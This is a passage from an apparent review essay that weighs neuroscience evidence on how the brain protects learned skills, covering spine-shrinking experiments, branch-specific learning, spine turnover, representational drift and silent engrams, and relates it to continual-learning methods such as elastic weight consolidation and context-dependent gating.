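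The area covered by the light is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an experiment on living animals that Saneyoshi and colleagues also cite, blue light slightly enlarged spine heads in the nucleus accumbens, a structure below the neocortex, even though such light spreads through tissue and cannot target a single spine. The light was pulsed ten times a second for ten minutes, but each pulse lasted only half a millisecond, so the total exposure was three seconds. The length of exposure may therefore matter more than the area covered, unless the two regions respond differently. The proteins also differed, because AS-PaRac1 binds to the dense patch in the spine, while the Rac1 in the slice experiment could drift away.

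None of this overturns the 2015 result, because Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues saw their labelled spines shrink, but other laboratories cannot assume that activating Rac1 will weaken a synapse. The mechanism is also uncertain. Costa and colleagues describe evidence that Rac1 affects AMPA receptors and speeds up the decay of potentiation, so the light might have impaired the skill through more than spine shrinkage. Saneyoshi and colleagues did not measure whether the enlarged spines carried stronger currents.

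### Lost or temporarily suppressed

Rac1 can suppress a memory without destroying it. *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory* (2019) describes an experiment that put light-activated Rac1 into hippocampal neurons that had been active during training. Shining light on these neurons on day 4 weakened the memory immediately, but by day 7 it had recovered to a normal or intermediate level.

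This experiment activated Rac1 throughout the neurons rather than only in potentiated spines, and in the hippocampus rather than the neocortex, so a motor skill might not recover in the same way. But the result shows that a test soon after the light cannot show whether a memory is gone or only temporarily inaccessible. The review *Engram neurons* (2023) cites the AS-PaRac1 experiment as evidence that losing synapses reduces access to stored information, which is a weaker claim than saying that the information is erased.

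Spines outside the targeted set may also change. In *Direct evidence for dendritic spine compensation and regeneration in Alzheimer's disease models*, Bhembre, Boskovic and colleagues (2025) developed a different way to remove spines with light. They took drebrin, which binds to actin in spines, and attached a protein that becomes destructive under green light. In hippocampal slices, neurons lost 36.6% of their spines within 24 hours, compared with 17.6% in controls. The surviving spines grew by an average of 38%, compared with 9% in controls. New spines then formed, and after a week the total had risen from 67% to 84% of its original level.

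The method removed fewer spines in the cortex of living mice, probably because the light did not penetrate far enough. Bhembre and colleagues therefore analysed the 45 of 123 dendrites that had lost more than 10% of their spines. Surviving spines on these dendrites were about 28% larger the next day. A week after the light, 20.2% of spines were new, compared with 8.7% before it.

Blue light in the rotarod experiment may have caused similar growth in unlabelled spines, changing the circuit in unintended ways. This compensatory growth alone is a poor explanation for the lost skill, because shrinking the other task's spines should have caused some too, yet it left the rotarod skill intact. Compensatory growth would be a greater problem in an experiment that waited several days before testing the animals, because by then it might have restored part of the skill or disrupted it further.

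### Other ways of reversing potentiation

Experiments with quite different tools support the link between potentiation and memory. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Nabavi, Fox and colleagues studied the amygdala, a structure below the neocortex that is essential for learned fear. They made the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala sensitive to light. Rats then learned to associate stimulation of these fibres, instead of a tone, with a foot shock. Later, the stimulation alone made the rats press a lever for rewards less often, which was the measure of fear.

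Nabavi and colleagues next stimulated the fibres with 900 slow pulses, one a second, a pattern that depresses synapses. A day later the rats no longer responded to the stimulation with fear. Five bursts at 100 pulses a second, a pattern that potentiates synapses, brought the fear back by the following day. They removed and restored the fear a second time in the same 12 rats. In recordings from anaesthetised rats, the slow pattern weakened the synaptic response to 82% of its starting level and the fast pattern raised it to 118%.

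Rats that had never received the paired shocks did not become afraid after the fast bursts. The bursts must therefore have acted on something that remained from the earlier training, either elsewhere in the brain or in features of the synapses that the slow pulses had not reversed. Depressing the synapses made the memory unusable without removing everything the rat had learned. Nabavi and colleagues describe this as inactivating and reactivating a memory.

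Goto, Bota and colleagues (2021), in *Stepwise synaptic plasticity events drive the early phase of memory consolidation*, came closer to the AS-PaRac1 design by reversing potentiation only in recently strengthened spines. They fused cofilin, which accumulates in such spines and helps to stabilise their actin, to SuperNova, a protein that releases damaging oxygen compounds under light. Goto (2022), in *Synaptic plasticity during systems memory consolidation*, says that light reversed a spine's growth only within about 30 minutes of potentiation. It did not affect ordinary transmission or prevent the synapse from potentiating again.

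Because this period was short, the researchers could find out when the necessary potentiation took place. Mice learned to avoid a place where they had received a shock. Light in the hippocampus impaired the memory if it came immediately after training, or during sleep over the next several hours. It had no effect while the mice were awake in those later hours, or more than a day after the shock. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal part of the neocortex, light had no effect on the day of training but removed the memory if it came during sleep the next day.

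The cingulate result supports the view that some memories require new potentiation in the neocortex. But as with AS-PaRac1, the lack of an effect at later times is hard to interpret. The light could no longer reverse the earlier potentiation, so the mice's memory might still have depended on it. The experiment shows when the necessary changes formed, but not how long the memory depended on them.

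Older work described by Goto does suggest that potentiation becomes harder to undo over time. In slices of guinea pig hippocampus, a long series of slow pulses readily reversed potentiation 20 minutes after it began, but less readily after 100 minutes. A test of protection needs to measure how easily a strengthened synapse changes, and this experiment does. But it covers hours in an isolated slice rather than months in the neocortex, and it does not involve learning a second task.

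*Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear* (2025) describes mice that learned to fear a place where they had been shocked. The researchers then introduced an altered enzyme that causes synaptic depression into amygdala neurons that had been active during learning, which impaired long-term memory. Like Nabavi and colleagues' experiment, this study concerns fear memory outside the neocortex, so it supports the general case for potentiation more than the specific case about motor skills.

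### Necessity and sufficiency

Hoshiba and colleagues call potentiation necessary for a memory if interfering with it prevents the animal from showing the memory, and sufficient if producing it artificially creates the memory. The AS-PaRac1 experiment tests only necessity because, as *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* (2020) notes, the protein can disrupt potentiated synapses but cannot strengthen them. Showing sufficiency would require strengthening the right spines in an untrained mouse and finding that it could stay on the rotarod.

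Nabavi and colleagues concluded that potentiation of the amygdala's sound inputs may be necessary but not sufficient for the fear memory, since potentiating them in untrained rats had no effect. They suggested that only some of the inputs need to strengthen, perhaps those onto neurons that the shock also activates, or that pairing the stimulation with a shock also causes other changes. The 2025 study's title calls potentiation sufficient when it occurs in the neurons active during learning. Both conclusions can be correct, because strengthening a whole bundle of inputs is much less selective than strengthening synapses on chosen cells.

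Even if a skill requires certain spines, that is only limited evidence that they store it. Shrinking the spines may remove the skill because they hold what the mouse learned, or because they belong to a circuit that holds it elsewhere. Researchers have also evoked a memory by directly stimulating neurons in mice whose potentiation they had blocked. A skill may also stop depending on the motor cortex once learned, as Kogan and colleagues describe in lever-pressing rats.

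Evidence that these spines are necessary for the skill is still useful for the comparison with elastic weight consolidation. Shrinking a set of spines and measuring the loss of skill gives a rough estimate of the whole set's importance, much as elastic weight consolidation estimates the importance of each weight. The experiment shows that spines potentiated by rotarod training matter more to that skill than spines potentiated by another task. Testing whether they also matter more than the old, stable spines around them would require shrinking a similar number of those instead.

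Experiments that change spines directly cannot show whether important spines resist change during later learning, as important weights do in elastic weight consolidation. Testing this requires an experiment in which later learning could change those spines. That could happen in the other study that Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite on erasure, in which Cichon and Gan trained mice on two tasks.

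## Experiments on keeping two skills on separate dendritic branches

Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan, in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca²⁺ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (2015), found that the motor cortex tends to handle two tasks on different branches of the same neuron. When they disabled the cells that keep the tasks apart, learning a second task weakened spines that the first had strengthened, and performance on the first task got worse. This suggests that old synapses can stay changeable without the skill being lost, if new learning goes elsewhere. This kind of protection can be called "separation", to distinguish it from the "stabilisation" in elastic weight consolidation, which makes the old synapses themselves harder to change.

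### Two tasks on one neuron

The dendrite of a layer 5 pyramidal cell rises towards the surface of the brain and ends in a cluster of thin branches, the apical tuft, which can produce their own electrical events. In a calcium spike, channels in the dendrite open and let in calcium ions, which set off the reactions that change synapses. Kerlin and colleagues (2019) distinguish several sources of calcium in dendrites. The neuron's output signals can travel backwards from the cell body and raise calcium widely. Calcium spikes that begin in the tuft tend to involve many branches at once, but other spikes can start in a single thin branch, and keeping two skills on separate branches depends on events that stay local.

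Cichon and Gan trained mice to run forwards or backwards on a small treadmill while they imaged calcium in the tufts of layer 5 cells. The two directions evoked calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron. Spines that were active when a spike occurred on their branch grew stronger, and the change lasted. Backward running rarely caused spikes on the branches where forward running did, so it was unlikely to alter the spines there.

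Interneurons (neurons that connect only to nearby cells) that release the signalling molecule somatostatin help keep the two tasks on separate branches. They inhibit pyramidal cells, mainly by acting on the pyramidal cells' dendrites. When these interneurons were silenced, the two tasks often produced calcium spikes on the same branch. A spine potentiated by the first task then weakened if it was active a few seconds before a calcium spike caused by the second task. The neurons also lost the extra activity they had gained from the first task, and the mice lost some of their improvement.

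### Interference and erasure

Cichon and Gan damaged a skill without erasing any spines. They silenced a different type of cell, and what the mice learned next interfered with the earlier skill. The same process causes forgetting in a network trained on split MNIST. Kirkpatrick and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as evidence that erasing spines removes a skill, together with the AS-PaRac1 experiment, in which light shrank recently strengthened spines.

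According to a New York University press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning*, the animal "lost the information it had just learned" when the researchers turned the interneurons off. This description suggests that the memory was erased. It also omits the second task, and without that task the result has little bearing on continual learning.

Shrinking spines tests whether a skill depends on them, while forcing two tasks onto one branch tests whether spines that hold a skill can withstand new learning. In Cichon and Gan's mice, many could not. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also cite Cichon and Gan's study for their broader suggestion that the neocortex protects what it has learned. The study supports that suggestion well, but the protection came from new learning taking place on separate branches.

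These results don't show that the neocortex never stabilises synapses. The first task was recent, so any slow process that makes spines resistant to weakening might not have finished. Besides bringing the tasks onto the same branches, silencing the interneurons also removed inhibition from the dendrites, which changes how strongly they respond and could have made their spines unusually easy to weaken.

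Pagkalos, Makarov and Poirazi (2023), in *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*, write that findings such as Cichon and Gan's inspired elastic weight consolidation and a similar method, synaptic intelligence. But Cichon and Gan's result more directly suggests a different design, in which each task trains its own part of the network.

### New spines after sleep

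*Sleep promotes branch-specific formation of dendritic spines after learning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study from Gan's laboratory, found that after mice learned a running task, new spines appeared on only some of the tuft branches of a layer 5 cell. Learning a different running task produced new spines on a different set of branches. The new spines from one task also survived when the mice learned another.

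Kirkpatrick and colleagues also cite this study as evidence of protection. But the use of different branches fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that different skills occupy different synapses. If so, the first task's spines would not need special protection.

The 2020 review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* reports that depriving mice of sleep directly after training reduced both the formation of new spines and the retention of the skill. Neurons that had been active during the task became active again during non-REM sleep, and disrupting this reactivation prevented the branch-specific growth. The finding therefore involves replay as well as synaptic consolidation.

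The same review describes work by Maret and colleagues, who found that adolescent mice lost more spines than they formed while asleep and formed more than they lost while awake, so the total stayed about the same over 24 hours. This finding and the previous one can both be true if sleep removes spines across the cortex in general but adds a few on the branches that a recent task used. Later work from Gan's group found that some of the new spines also disappear during sleep in the hours after training.

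*Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* presents spine weakening as helpful. Sleep helped mice consolidate the skill of running on a complex wheel, and the benefit depended on how much the other spines weakened during that sleep. The researchers suggest that this weakening gives the remaining spines a relative advantage and leaves them ready to strengthen further in the next session. They also point out that earlier experiments on sleep loss had not tested whether changes in spine turnover correlated with changes in task consolidation. Spine growth and task retention both fell after sleep deprivation, but that does not establish that one caused the other.

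### How independent the branches are

Separation by branch requires neighbouring branches of a neuron to behave differently, and recordings from other laboratories cast doubt on how often they do. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* reports calcium imaging of mouse primary visual cortex. Signals in sibling tuft branches had an average correlation of 0.92, regardless of their position in the branching pattern. The microscope could detect local events, because individual spines sometimes showed calcium signals that were absent from the surrounding dendrite.

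Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, likewise found that activity in the apical dendrites closely followed that in the cell body. Neither visual stimuli nor running changed the correlation, so running alone does not make dendrites independent, at least in the conditions they tested.

These results do not directly contradict Cichon and Gan's, because these mice were not learning two motor tasks. Rare local spikes might also be important, since a few during learning could change synapses without much affecting a correlation calculated over a whole recording. But if most calcium signals reach every branch, something else must prevent them from altering the spines that hold old skills. A repeat of the two-task experiment in the motor cortex by an independent laboratory would be a better test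 than more recordings from the visual cortex.

The more modest claim that branches can differ has better support. *Dendritic branch structure compartmentalizes voltage-dependent calcium influx* describes layer 2/3 cells in which a signal travelling back from the cell body raised calcium in some branches but not in their sister branches. The unresponsive branches had a more elaborate structure, which made the signal smaller there. This difference comes from the shape of the dendrite, so it would not by itself assign forward running to one branch and backward running to another. That would require a difference that changes with the task.

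### Gating units in artificial networks

Units in ordinary artificial networks have no branches, so the nearest equivalent is to give each task its own set of units. Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman did this in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* (2018). In context-dependent gating, or XdG, a signal that identifies the task switches off a large share of the hidden units, chosen at random for each task and then kept fixed. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which uses a version of the method, explains that this protects old tasks because a unit that is off contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no gradient during training and its weights don't change. A weight can still change when a later task switches on the units it connects.

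Masse and colleagues tested sequences of up to 100 tasks, each with the pixels of MNIST digits shuffled in a different fixed order. Zenke and Laborieux, who replot the results, find it surprising that gating alone did worse than methods such as synaptic intelligence. Combining gating with synaptic intelligence worked better than either method alone.

A calculation makes the weakness of gating alone less surprising. Suppose each hidden unit is active in a given task with probability q, independently of the other units and tasks. A later task can change a weight between two hidden units only if it activates both, which has probability q². The expected share of the first task's weights that n later tasks leave untouched is then

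(1 − q²)ⁿ

If a fifth of the units are active in each task, 96% of these weights are unchanged after one later task, 69% after nine, and under 2% after 99. Weights from the input pixels change more often because no mask switches off the pixels. Each later task can change a fifth of them, leaving only 13% untouched after nine later tasks. Changing a weight may do little damage, but random gating cannot give 100 tasks separate sets of weights.

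Activating fewer units reduces the overlap but leaves each task with less capacity. With a tenth of the units active, about 37% of the first task's hidden-to-hidden weights would remain untouched after 99 more tasks, but each task could use only 1% of the network's hidden-to-hidden weights, instead of 4%. Because the masks are random, two closely related tasks share no more units than two unrelated ones, so they have little chance to benefit from each other.

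Gating and stabilisation work well together because gating reduces the number of conflicts between tasks, and stabilisation protects the weights that tasks still share. Stabilisation alone has to handle every conflict in the same set of weights, and it can fail even on short sequences of tasks. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* trained networks with feedback connections on four tasks in turn, using synaptic intelligence to stabilise the weights. No strength of protection let the networks both keep old tasks and learn new ones. Even protection too weak to prevent forgetting interfered with new learning.

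With gating, someone tells the network which task it faces, a large advantage that the comparison can obscure. Van de Ven and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually assume the context is always clear. When it isn't, the network needs another algorithm to identify the context, which has proved difficult. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) contrasts the external cue in XdG with gates that arise from the network's own activity. A mouse on a treadmill gets plenty of information about which way it is running, but how that information would reach the right interneurons is unknown.

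Whole-unit gating is also coarser than what Cichon and Gan observed, since different tasks in their study involved different branches of the same neuron. Pagkalos and colleagues describe a closer match, designed by Iyer and colleagues (2022), in which each unit has several artificial dendrites that receive signals about the context. A unit becomes active only when it gets both sensory input and a context signal on at least one dendrite, so different tasks activate largely separate groups of units. The dendrites in this design still determine whether the whole unit takes part, whereas in the mice they seemed to determine where on the neuron learning took place.

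### Gating plasticity on single dendrites

*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, 2026) models learning in dendrites. The networks store each item as an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that fire together. If two assemblies share neurons, forming the second would normally disturb connections within the first.

In a thread about the preprint, Miehl (2025) explains how the model avoids this. Each neuron has a cell body that fires and several dendritic compartments. Synapses change according to the voltage in their own compartment, and the balance of excitation and inhibition there determines how much they strengthen or weaken. Different groups of inhibitory neurons control different compartments. Together these groups represent the context, so a change of context releases one compartment from inhibition while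 learning remains blocked in the others.

Onasch and colleagues connected 400 of these neurons into a network. When they switched on one context, an assembly formed through synapses on the released dendrites. In another context, some of the same neurons could join a second assembly through different dendrites, and the first assembly's connections stayed intact. The network could later recall a whole assembly from part of its input, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster to which one of the researchers belongs.

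The team then joined several such networks to represent different brain areas. An assembly in one area could form a counterpart in another (a projection), and assemblies in different areas could become linked (an association). Miehl reports that learning these connections caused no decay in the earlier ones. In a final test, the model received images and sounds of letters and numbers. Some images were ambiguous on their own, but a downstream area used context-specific assemblies to tell them apart.

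The model makes it plausible that dendritic inhibition, as in Cichon and Gan's experiment, is enough to keep overlapping memories apart. It does not explain how the brain would assign contexts to dendrites, because Onasch and colleagues assume that inhibitory groups already carry the context signal. Two conflicting tasks with the same signal would presumably compete for the same synapses. The number of compartments on each neuron also limits how many contexts it can keep fully separate.

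Inhibition may control recall as well as learning. In another 2026 model, *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories*, gating helps select among overlapping memories. This makes experiments that silence interneurons harder to interpret, since a mouse that performs badly might still have the old memory but be unable to recall it. Cichon and Gan's evidence that the spines themselves weakened makes it less likely that failed recall is the whole explanation.

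### Telling separation from stabilisation

To distinguish separation from stabilisation, an experiment must make new learning act on the spines that support the old skill. If separation alone protects the skill, those spines should then change as readily as other spines of similar size and age on the same branch. If stabilisation protects it, they should change less.

Cichon and Gan did part of this test by bringing both tasks onto the same branch, and the weakening they found supports separation. A fuller version would compare the weakened spines with matched spines that the first task had not potentiated. It would also avoid silencing interneurons throughout the area, perhaps by triggering calcium spikes on a single branch. Researchers could then release glutamate onto individual spines in a pattern known to weaken synapses, and measure how much of this stimulation each spine withstands.

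Another test, which requires no change to inhibition, is to study spines that two tasks naturally share, as Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues' rotarod and beam tasks shared some. Separation cannot protect these spines, so if they keep their strength when the second task would otherwise weaken them, something else must be stabilising them.

The delay between tasks is just as important. The same experiment could introduce the conflicting task one day after the first in some mice and two months after in others. If day-old spines weakened but two-month-old spines did not, separation would protect new skills until a slower process had stabilised their synapses. If both weakened equally, even a skill that had lasted for months would still depend on new learning occurring away from its spines.

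## Evidence that memories can outlast or bypass synapses

Separation and stabilisation both protect the synapses that hold a memory. Neither can explain lasting memory if those synapses disappear anyway or if the memory is stored elsewhere, and experiments have raised both possibilities. Spines appear and disappear in untrained animals, and neurons change their responses while behaviour stays the same. Mice can recall a fear even when the usual strengthening of synapses has failed, and rats can perform a learned movement after losing their motor cortex.

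### Spines that do not last

The clearest case of spine turnover comes from the hippocampus. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) used a miniature lens system to track spines for up to about 14 weeks in CA1, a hippocampal area deep below the neocortex. Spines there are so crowded that neighbours blur together in the images. When the researchers checked brain slices with a sharper microscope, 23% of what had looked like single spines were pairs and 6% were triplets. A blurred pair disappears only when both spines are gone, so a simple count overstates how stable spines are.

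To correct for this, Attardo and colleagues calculated what their microscope would have shown for many combinations of spine density, average lifetime and share of permanent spines. The combination that best matched the real data had no permanent spines and an average lifetime of about 10 days. At that rate, half of the spines present today would disappear within a week and about 95% within a month.

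Attardo and colleagues applied the same analysis to an earlier set of neocortical images covering 28 days and estimated that about 60% of the spines were stable. Models without permanent spines fitted those data extremely poorly. They could not rule out that some CA1 spines were permanent, but the share would have to be far smaller than in the neocortex.

Attardo and colleagues think their result supports the idea that synapses store memories, because near-complete replacement of CA1 spines would take about three to six weeks, and a mouse's memory for places and events depends on the hippocampus for about that long. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* explains that disrupting a mouse's hippocampus destroys memories less than a month old but spares older ones, which have already moved to the neocortex.

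The lifetime of CA1 spines matches the duration of the memory only loosely. A memory spread evenly over these spines would lose half of them in the first week, yet the mouse remembers for several weeks. The memory must therefore survive the loss of many spines, depend on unusually long-lived ones, or be renewed as old spines disappear. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the mice did not learn a task and nobody knows which of the spines, if any, held a memory.

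Later work supports the high turnover but suggests it is not entirely random. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* (2018) used a sharper microscope in living mice and found high turnover over four days, though in only 14 dendrites from three animals. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026) links the stability of CA1 spines to their functional connections. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) tracked the volumes of 871 CA1 spines over 13 days and found that the size ranking of spines on each neuron stayed moderately consistent.

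### Change without learning

Most spines in the neocortex are stable, which makes memory loss through synaptic turnover a less severe problem there but does not remove it. *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections* (Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that connections change considerably even when an animal is not learning. It calls this a fundamental challenge to the "synaptic trace theory", the view that the brain stores long-term information in its pattern of synaptic connections. If a memory is only as stable as its synapses, ordinary turnover should gradually destroy it.

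How much spine turnover threatens stored memories depends on which spines are replaced. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* (2015) cites experiments in which more than 5% of spines were exchanged every day under control conditions. If all spines were equally likely to be lost, a 5% daily loss would leave 21% of them after a month and about 0.05% after five months. But Yang and colleagues found that most adult spines in the barrel cortex were still there after five months. The daily exchange must therefore mainly involve a short-lived minority, leaving many spines that could hold old memories.

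Trettenbrein, in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016), draws a much stronger conclusion from the motor cortex studies by Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Trettenbrein argues that turnover is so high even without learning that the connections formed during learning will eventually vanish, which makes synapses a poor candidate for storing memory. This goes beyond the data, because both studies found that some new spines lasted for months, and neither showed that these spines were too few to matter. Langille and Brown, in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018), reply that memories form in networks of neurons, and that these networks cannot form without synaptic modification.

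In a rival theory, long-term memory is stored inside the neuron itself. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) describes one argument for this theory, which is that most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days. Even at five days, less than 2% of the original molecules would remain after a month. According to the review, however, individual molecules may not have to last as long as the memory. A synapse can keep its size while replacing its molecules, and a store inside the cell might also need to survive the replacement of its own.

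It is also hard to establish that an animal is learning nothing, because even a mouse in its home cage has experiences. Attardo and colleagues cite evidence that blocking NMDA receptors, which help trigger many forms of plasticity, slows the loss of spines in the neocortex. Part of the background turnover may therefore reflect everyday learning. But some turnover seems to happen regardless of activity. *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which spines kept changing in size without any activity.

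### Holding a memory collectively

A network might keep a memory even though none of its individual synapses is stable. Suppose that a memory depends on the average strength of N synapses within a group of neurons. If each synapse fluctuates independently by a typical amount σ, their average fluctuates by only

σ/√N

With 100 synapses, fluctuations of 50% in each one would change the average by about 5%. But averaging cannot preserve a memory by itself. If strengthened synapses all tend to drift back towards ordinary size, their average will too, so something must restore it for the memory to last.

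*Intrinsic Spine Dynamics* proposes how a memory could outlast individual spines. In its model, neurons that belong to the same memory tend to fire together spontaneously. A learning rule based on the timing of this firing strengthens the synapses between them, while random fluctuations pull all spines back towards a normal range of sizes. Together, these effects give the group's average spine size two stable levels, one high and one low. The average can stay high even as individual spines come and go. The fluctuations also stop the learning rule from enlarging spines unrelated to the memory.

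*Stable memory with unstable synapses* (2019) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which each memory is a recurring pattern of activity across the network. The network learned two stimuli, and its synapses then fluctuated for a period. Afterwards, a brief cue containing part of one stimulus brought back the corresponding pattern, while an unfamiliar cue produced no significant response.

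Mongillo and colleagues suggest a third possibility in *Inhibitory connectivity defines the realm of excitatory plasticity* (2018). They simulated a network with realistic synaptic strengths in which excitation and inhibition roughly cancel out. In *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections and functional stability* (2017), Loewenstein explains that the connections from inhibitory neurons largely determine which cells are active in such a network. Excitatory synapses can therefore change a lot without much effect on the pattern of activity.

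This last model fits Kirkpatrick and colleagues' argument least well, because dendritic spines mostly carry excitatory synapses. If inhibitory connections fix the pattern, imaging spines mostly misses the synapses whose stability matters. But those inhibitory synapses would then have to be stable, and the evidence on that is mixed. The 2026 study of CA1 found that inhibitory synapses on dendrites were only about as consistent in their size ranking as spines were. Learning reorganised these synapses and stabilised a different group, where the neuron's axon begins.

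All three models show that memories could survive synaptic turnover, but they do not show that the neocortex works this way. The first model depends on its neurons being reactivated together from time to time, so it is partly a theory of replay. However, the reactivation happens within a single network instead of between brain areas.

### Neurons whose responses drift

If synapses keep changing, neurons' responses might change too, and in some areas they do. *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit et al., 2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start signalled whether to turn left or right for a reward. They performed almost perfectly throughout, including on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the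 task overnight and relearning it.

Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, part of the neocortex that helps link what an animal sees with what it does. On any one day, about 29% of active neurons responded differently on left-turn and right-turn trials. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day the researchers identified them. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each neuron to predict its activity from the mouse's running and position and the type of trial. Over gaps of 10 to 20 days, only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship with these features. This gradual change in what neurons respond to is called representational drift.

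Drift would be less surprising in an area that the task did not need. In a separate group of mice, Driscoll and colleagues silenced the region with light, and performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance. This still happened weeks after the mice had mastered the task. (Silencing one area can disturb others connected to it, so the test is not completely specific.)

The information was more stable than the responses of the individual neurons that carried it. A decoder, which is a formula that predicts the type of trial from the activity of many neurons, still did better than chance on later days after being fitted on a single day, although its accuracy declined. Neurons often gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only 4.7% switched to the opposite preference. A switch harms the decoder more than a neuron falling silent does, because it adds evidence for the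 wrong type of trial instead of only removing evidence for the right one.

Driscoll and colleagues also point out that most changes in the activity of a large population of neurons do not affect a given readout. If **r** lists the activity of each neuron and the next area responds to a weighted sum **w**·**r**, any change Δ**r** for which **w**·Δ**r** = 0 leaves the sum unchanged. When the activity of 100 neurons changes at random, the change along **w** is, on average, only about a tenth of the total change's size. These remaining errors still add up over weeks, so the next area would probably have to adjust its connections to keep performance high.

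Two of the mice also learned to respond to two additional wall patterns while still performing the original task well. Neurons that responded to the new patterns tended to be ones that had recently responded to the old patterns, so the new learning did not keep the tasks apart by neuron, though different branches of the same neurons might still have handled each task. The new learning also did not change the rate of drift from day to day.

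Driscoll and colleagues recorded neural activity but did not image spines, so their results do not show directly that synapses were changing. A neuron's responses can also change because the neuron has become more excitable, or because the animal is behaving or paying attention differently. The statistical model accounted for the measured behaviour, but not for everything else the mice might have done.

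Recent work on the hippocampus does suggest a role for synapses. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire in particular locations, and these locations shift over time. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's Memory Maps Constantly Evolve to Capture Changing Experiences* (2025), researchers at the University of Chicago compared several models of plasticity and found that the shifts were best explained by behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, a rule in which calcium spikes trigger changes in synapses. On this account, the shifts are partly continued learning, and place cells may be recording small differences between experiences. The evidence is indirect, since a model can reproduce the shifts even if the mechanism it describes doesn't cause them. A stronger test would track a neuron's synapses and responses together to see whether one predicts the other.

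Drift may also matter less for motor skills. Driscoll and colleagues note that most studies of sensory and motor areas found stable responses or only slight shifts, and suggest that the large changes they saw could be specific to areas that must keep forming new associations.

### Recall without potentiation

The most direct challenge to potentiation's role in memory comes from a 2015 experiment in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT, discussed in a review by Hoshiba and colleagues. The researchers gave mice a foot shock in a particular box. Hippocampal neurons that were active during this training produced a light-sensitive channel, so the researchers could later use light to make the same cells fire. Immediately after training, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. The dose was high enough to prevent lasting potentiation but low enough to let the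 cells make the channel.

The next day, untreated mice froze in fear when they were put back in the box, and treated mice froze much less. In untreated mice, the labelled neurons had stronger synapses and more spines than their unlabelled neighbours, but in treated mice they had neither. The usual account would be that consolidation had failed and the memory was lost.

But when the researchers shone light on the labelled cells in a different, harmless box, treated and untreated mice froze equally. Light on cells labelled during a visit without a shock had no such effect. The treated mice had therefore kept some information linking the first set of cells to fear. The researchers found that the labelled cells in one part of the hippocampus still connected preferentially to labelled cells in the next part, with or without the drug. They proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory,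 and that stronger synapses help natural cues trigger recall.

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018) developed the idea further in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*. They call an engram, the physical trace of a memory, silent when light can evoke full recall but ordinary cues cannot. Neuroscience News' *A New Theory of Memory Formation* summarises the group's view that the important connections form within the first few minutes of an event.

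Hoshiba and colleagues reply that natural recall still failed. The treated mice remained forgetful in the original box even after the light had made them freeze elsewhere, so activating the memory did not repair it. Potentiation was necessary for the memory to guide behaviour without the light, which agrees with Nabavi and colleagues' finding that depressing synapses made a fear memory unusable.

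Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, accept that the drug left the memory in place, but argue that other evidence counts against attributing the failed recall to missing synaptic changes. One alternative is state-dependent memory, in which an animal recalls something best when its body is in the same state as during learning. A drug given just after training might become part of that state, so a mouse without the drug would lack one of the cues for recall. If this is right, the experiment is weaker evidence of what potentiation does in normal recall.

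The result does not show that memory is stored outside synapses, because a pattern of connections between neurons is a pattern of synapses. The experiment separates the strength of the connections from their existence, and suggests that information can remain after the extra strength is gone. The light may also have compensated for weak synapses by activating many cells at once. Some of the preferential connections could have existed before training, because neurons that are already connected are more likely to become active together. In that case, training might have selected an existing pathway instead of building a new one.

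### A skill that no longer needs the motor cortex

The lever-pressing rats described earlier raise a different problem for the spine experiments, because the rats did not need the motor cortex to perform the skill once they had learned it. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained the rats to wait about 700 milliseconds between two presses, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that the senior researcher, Bence Ölveczky, had assumed, like nearly all other scientists, that such learned movements originate in the motor cortex.

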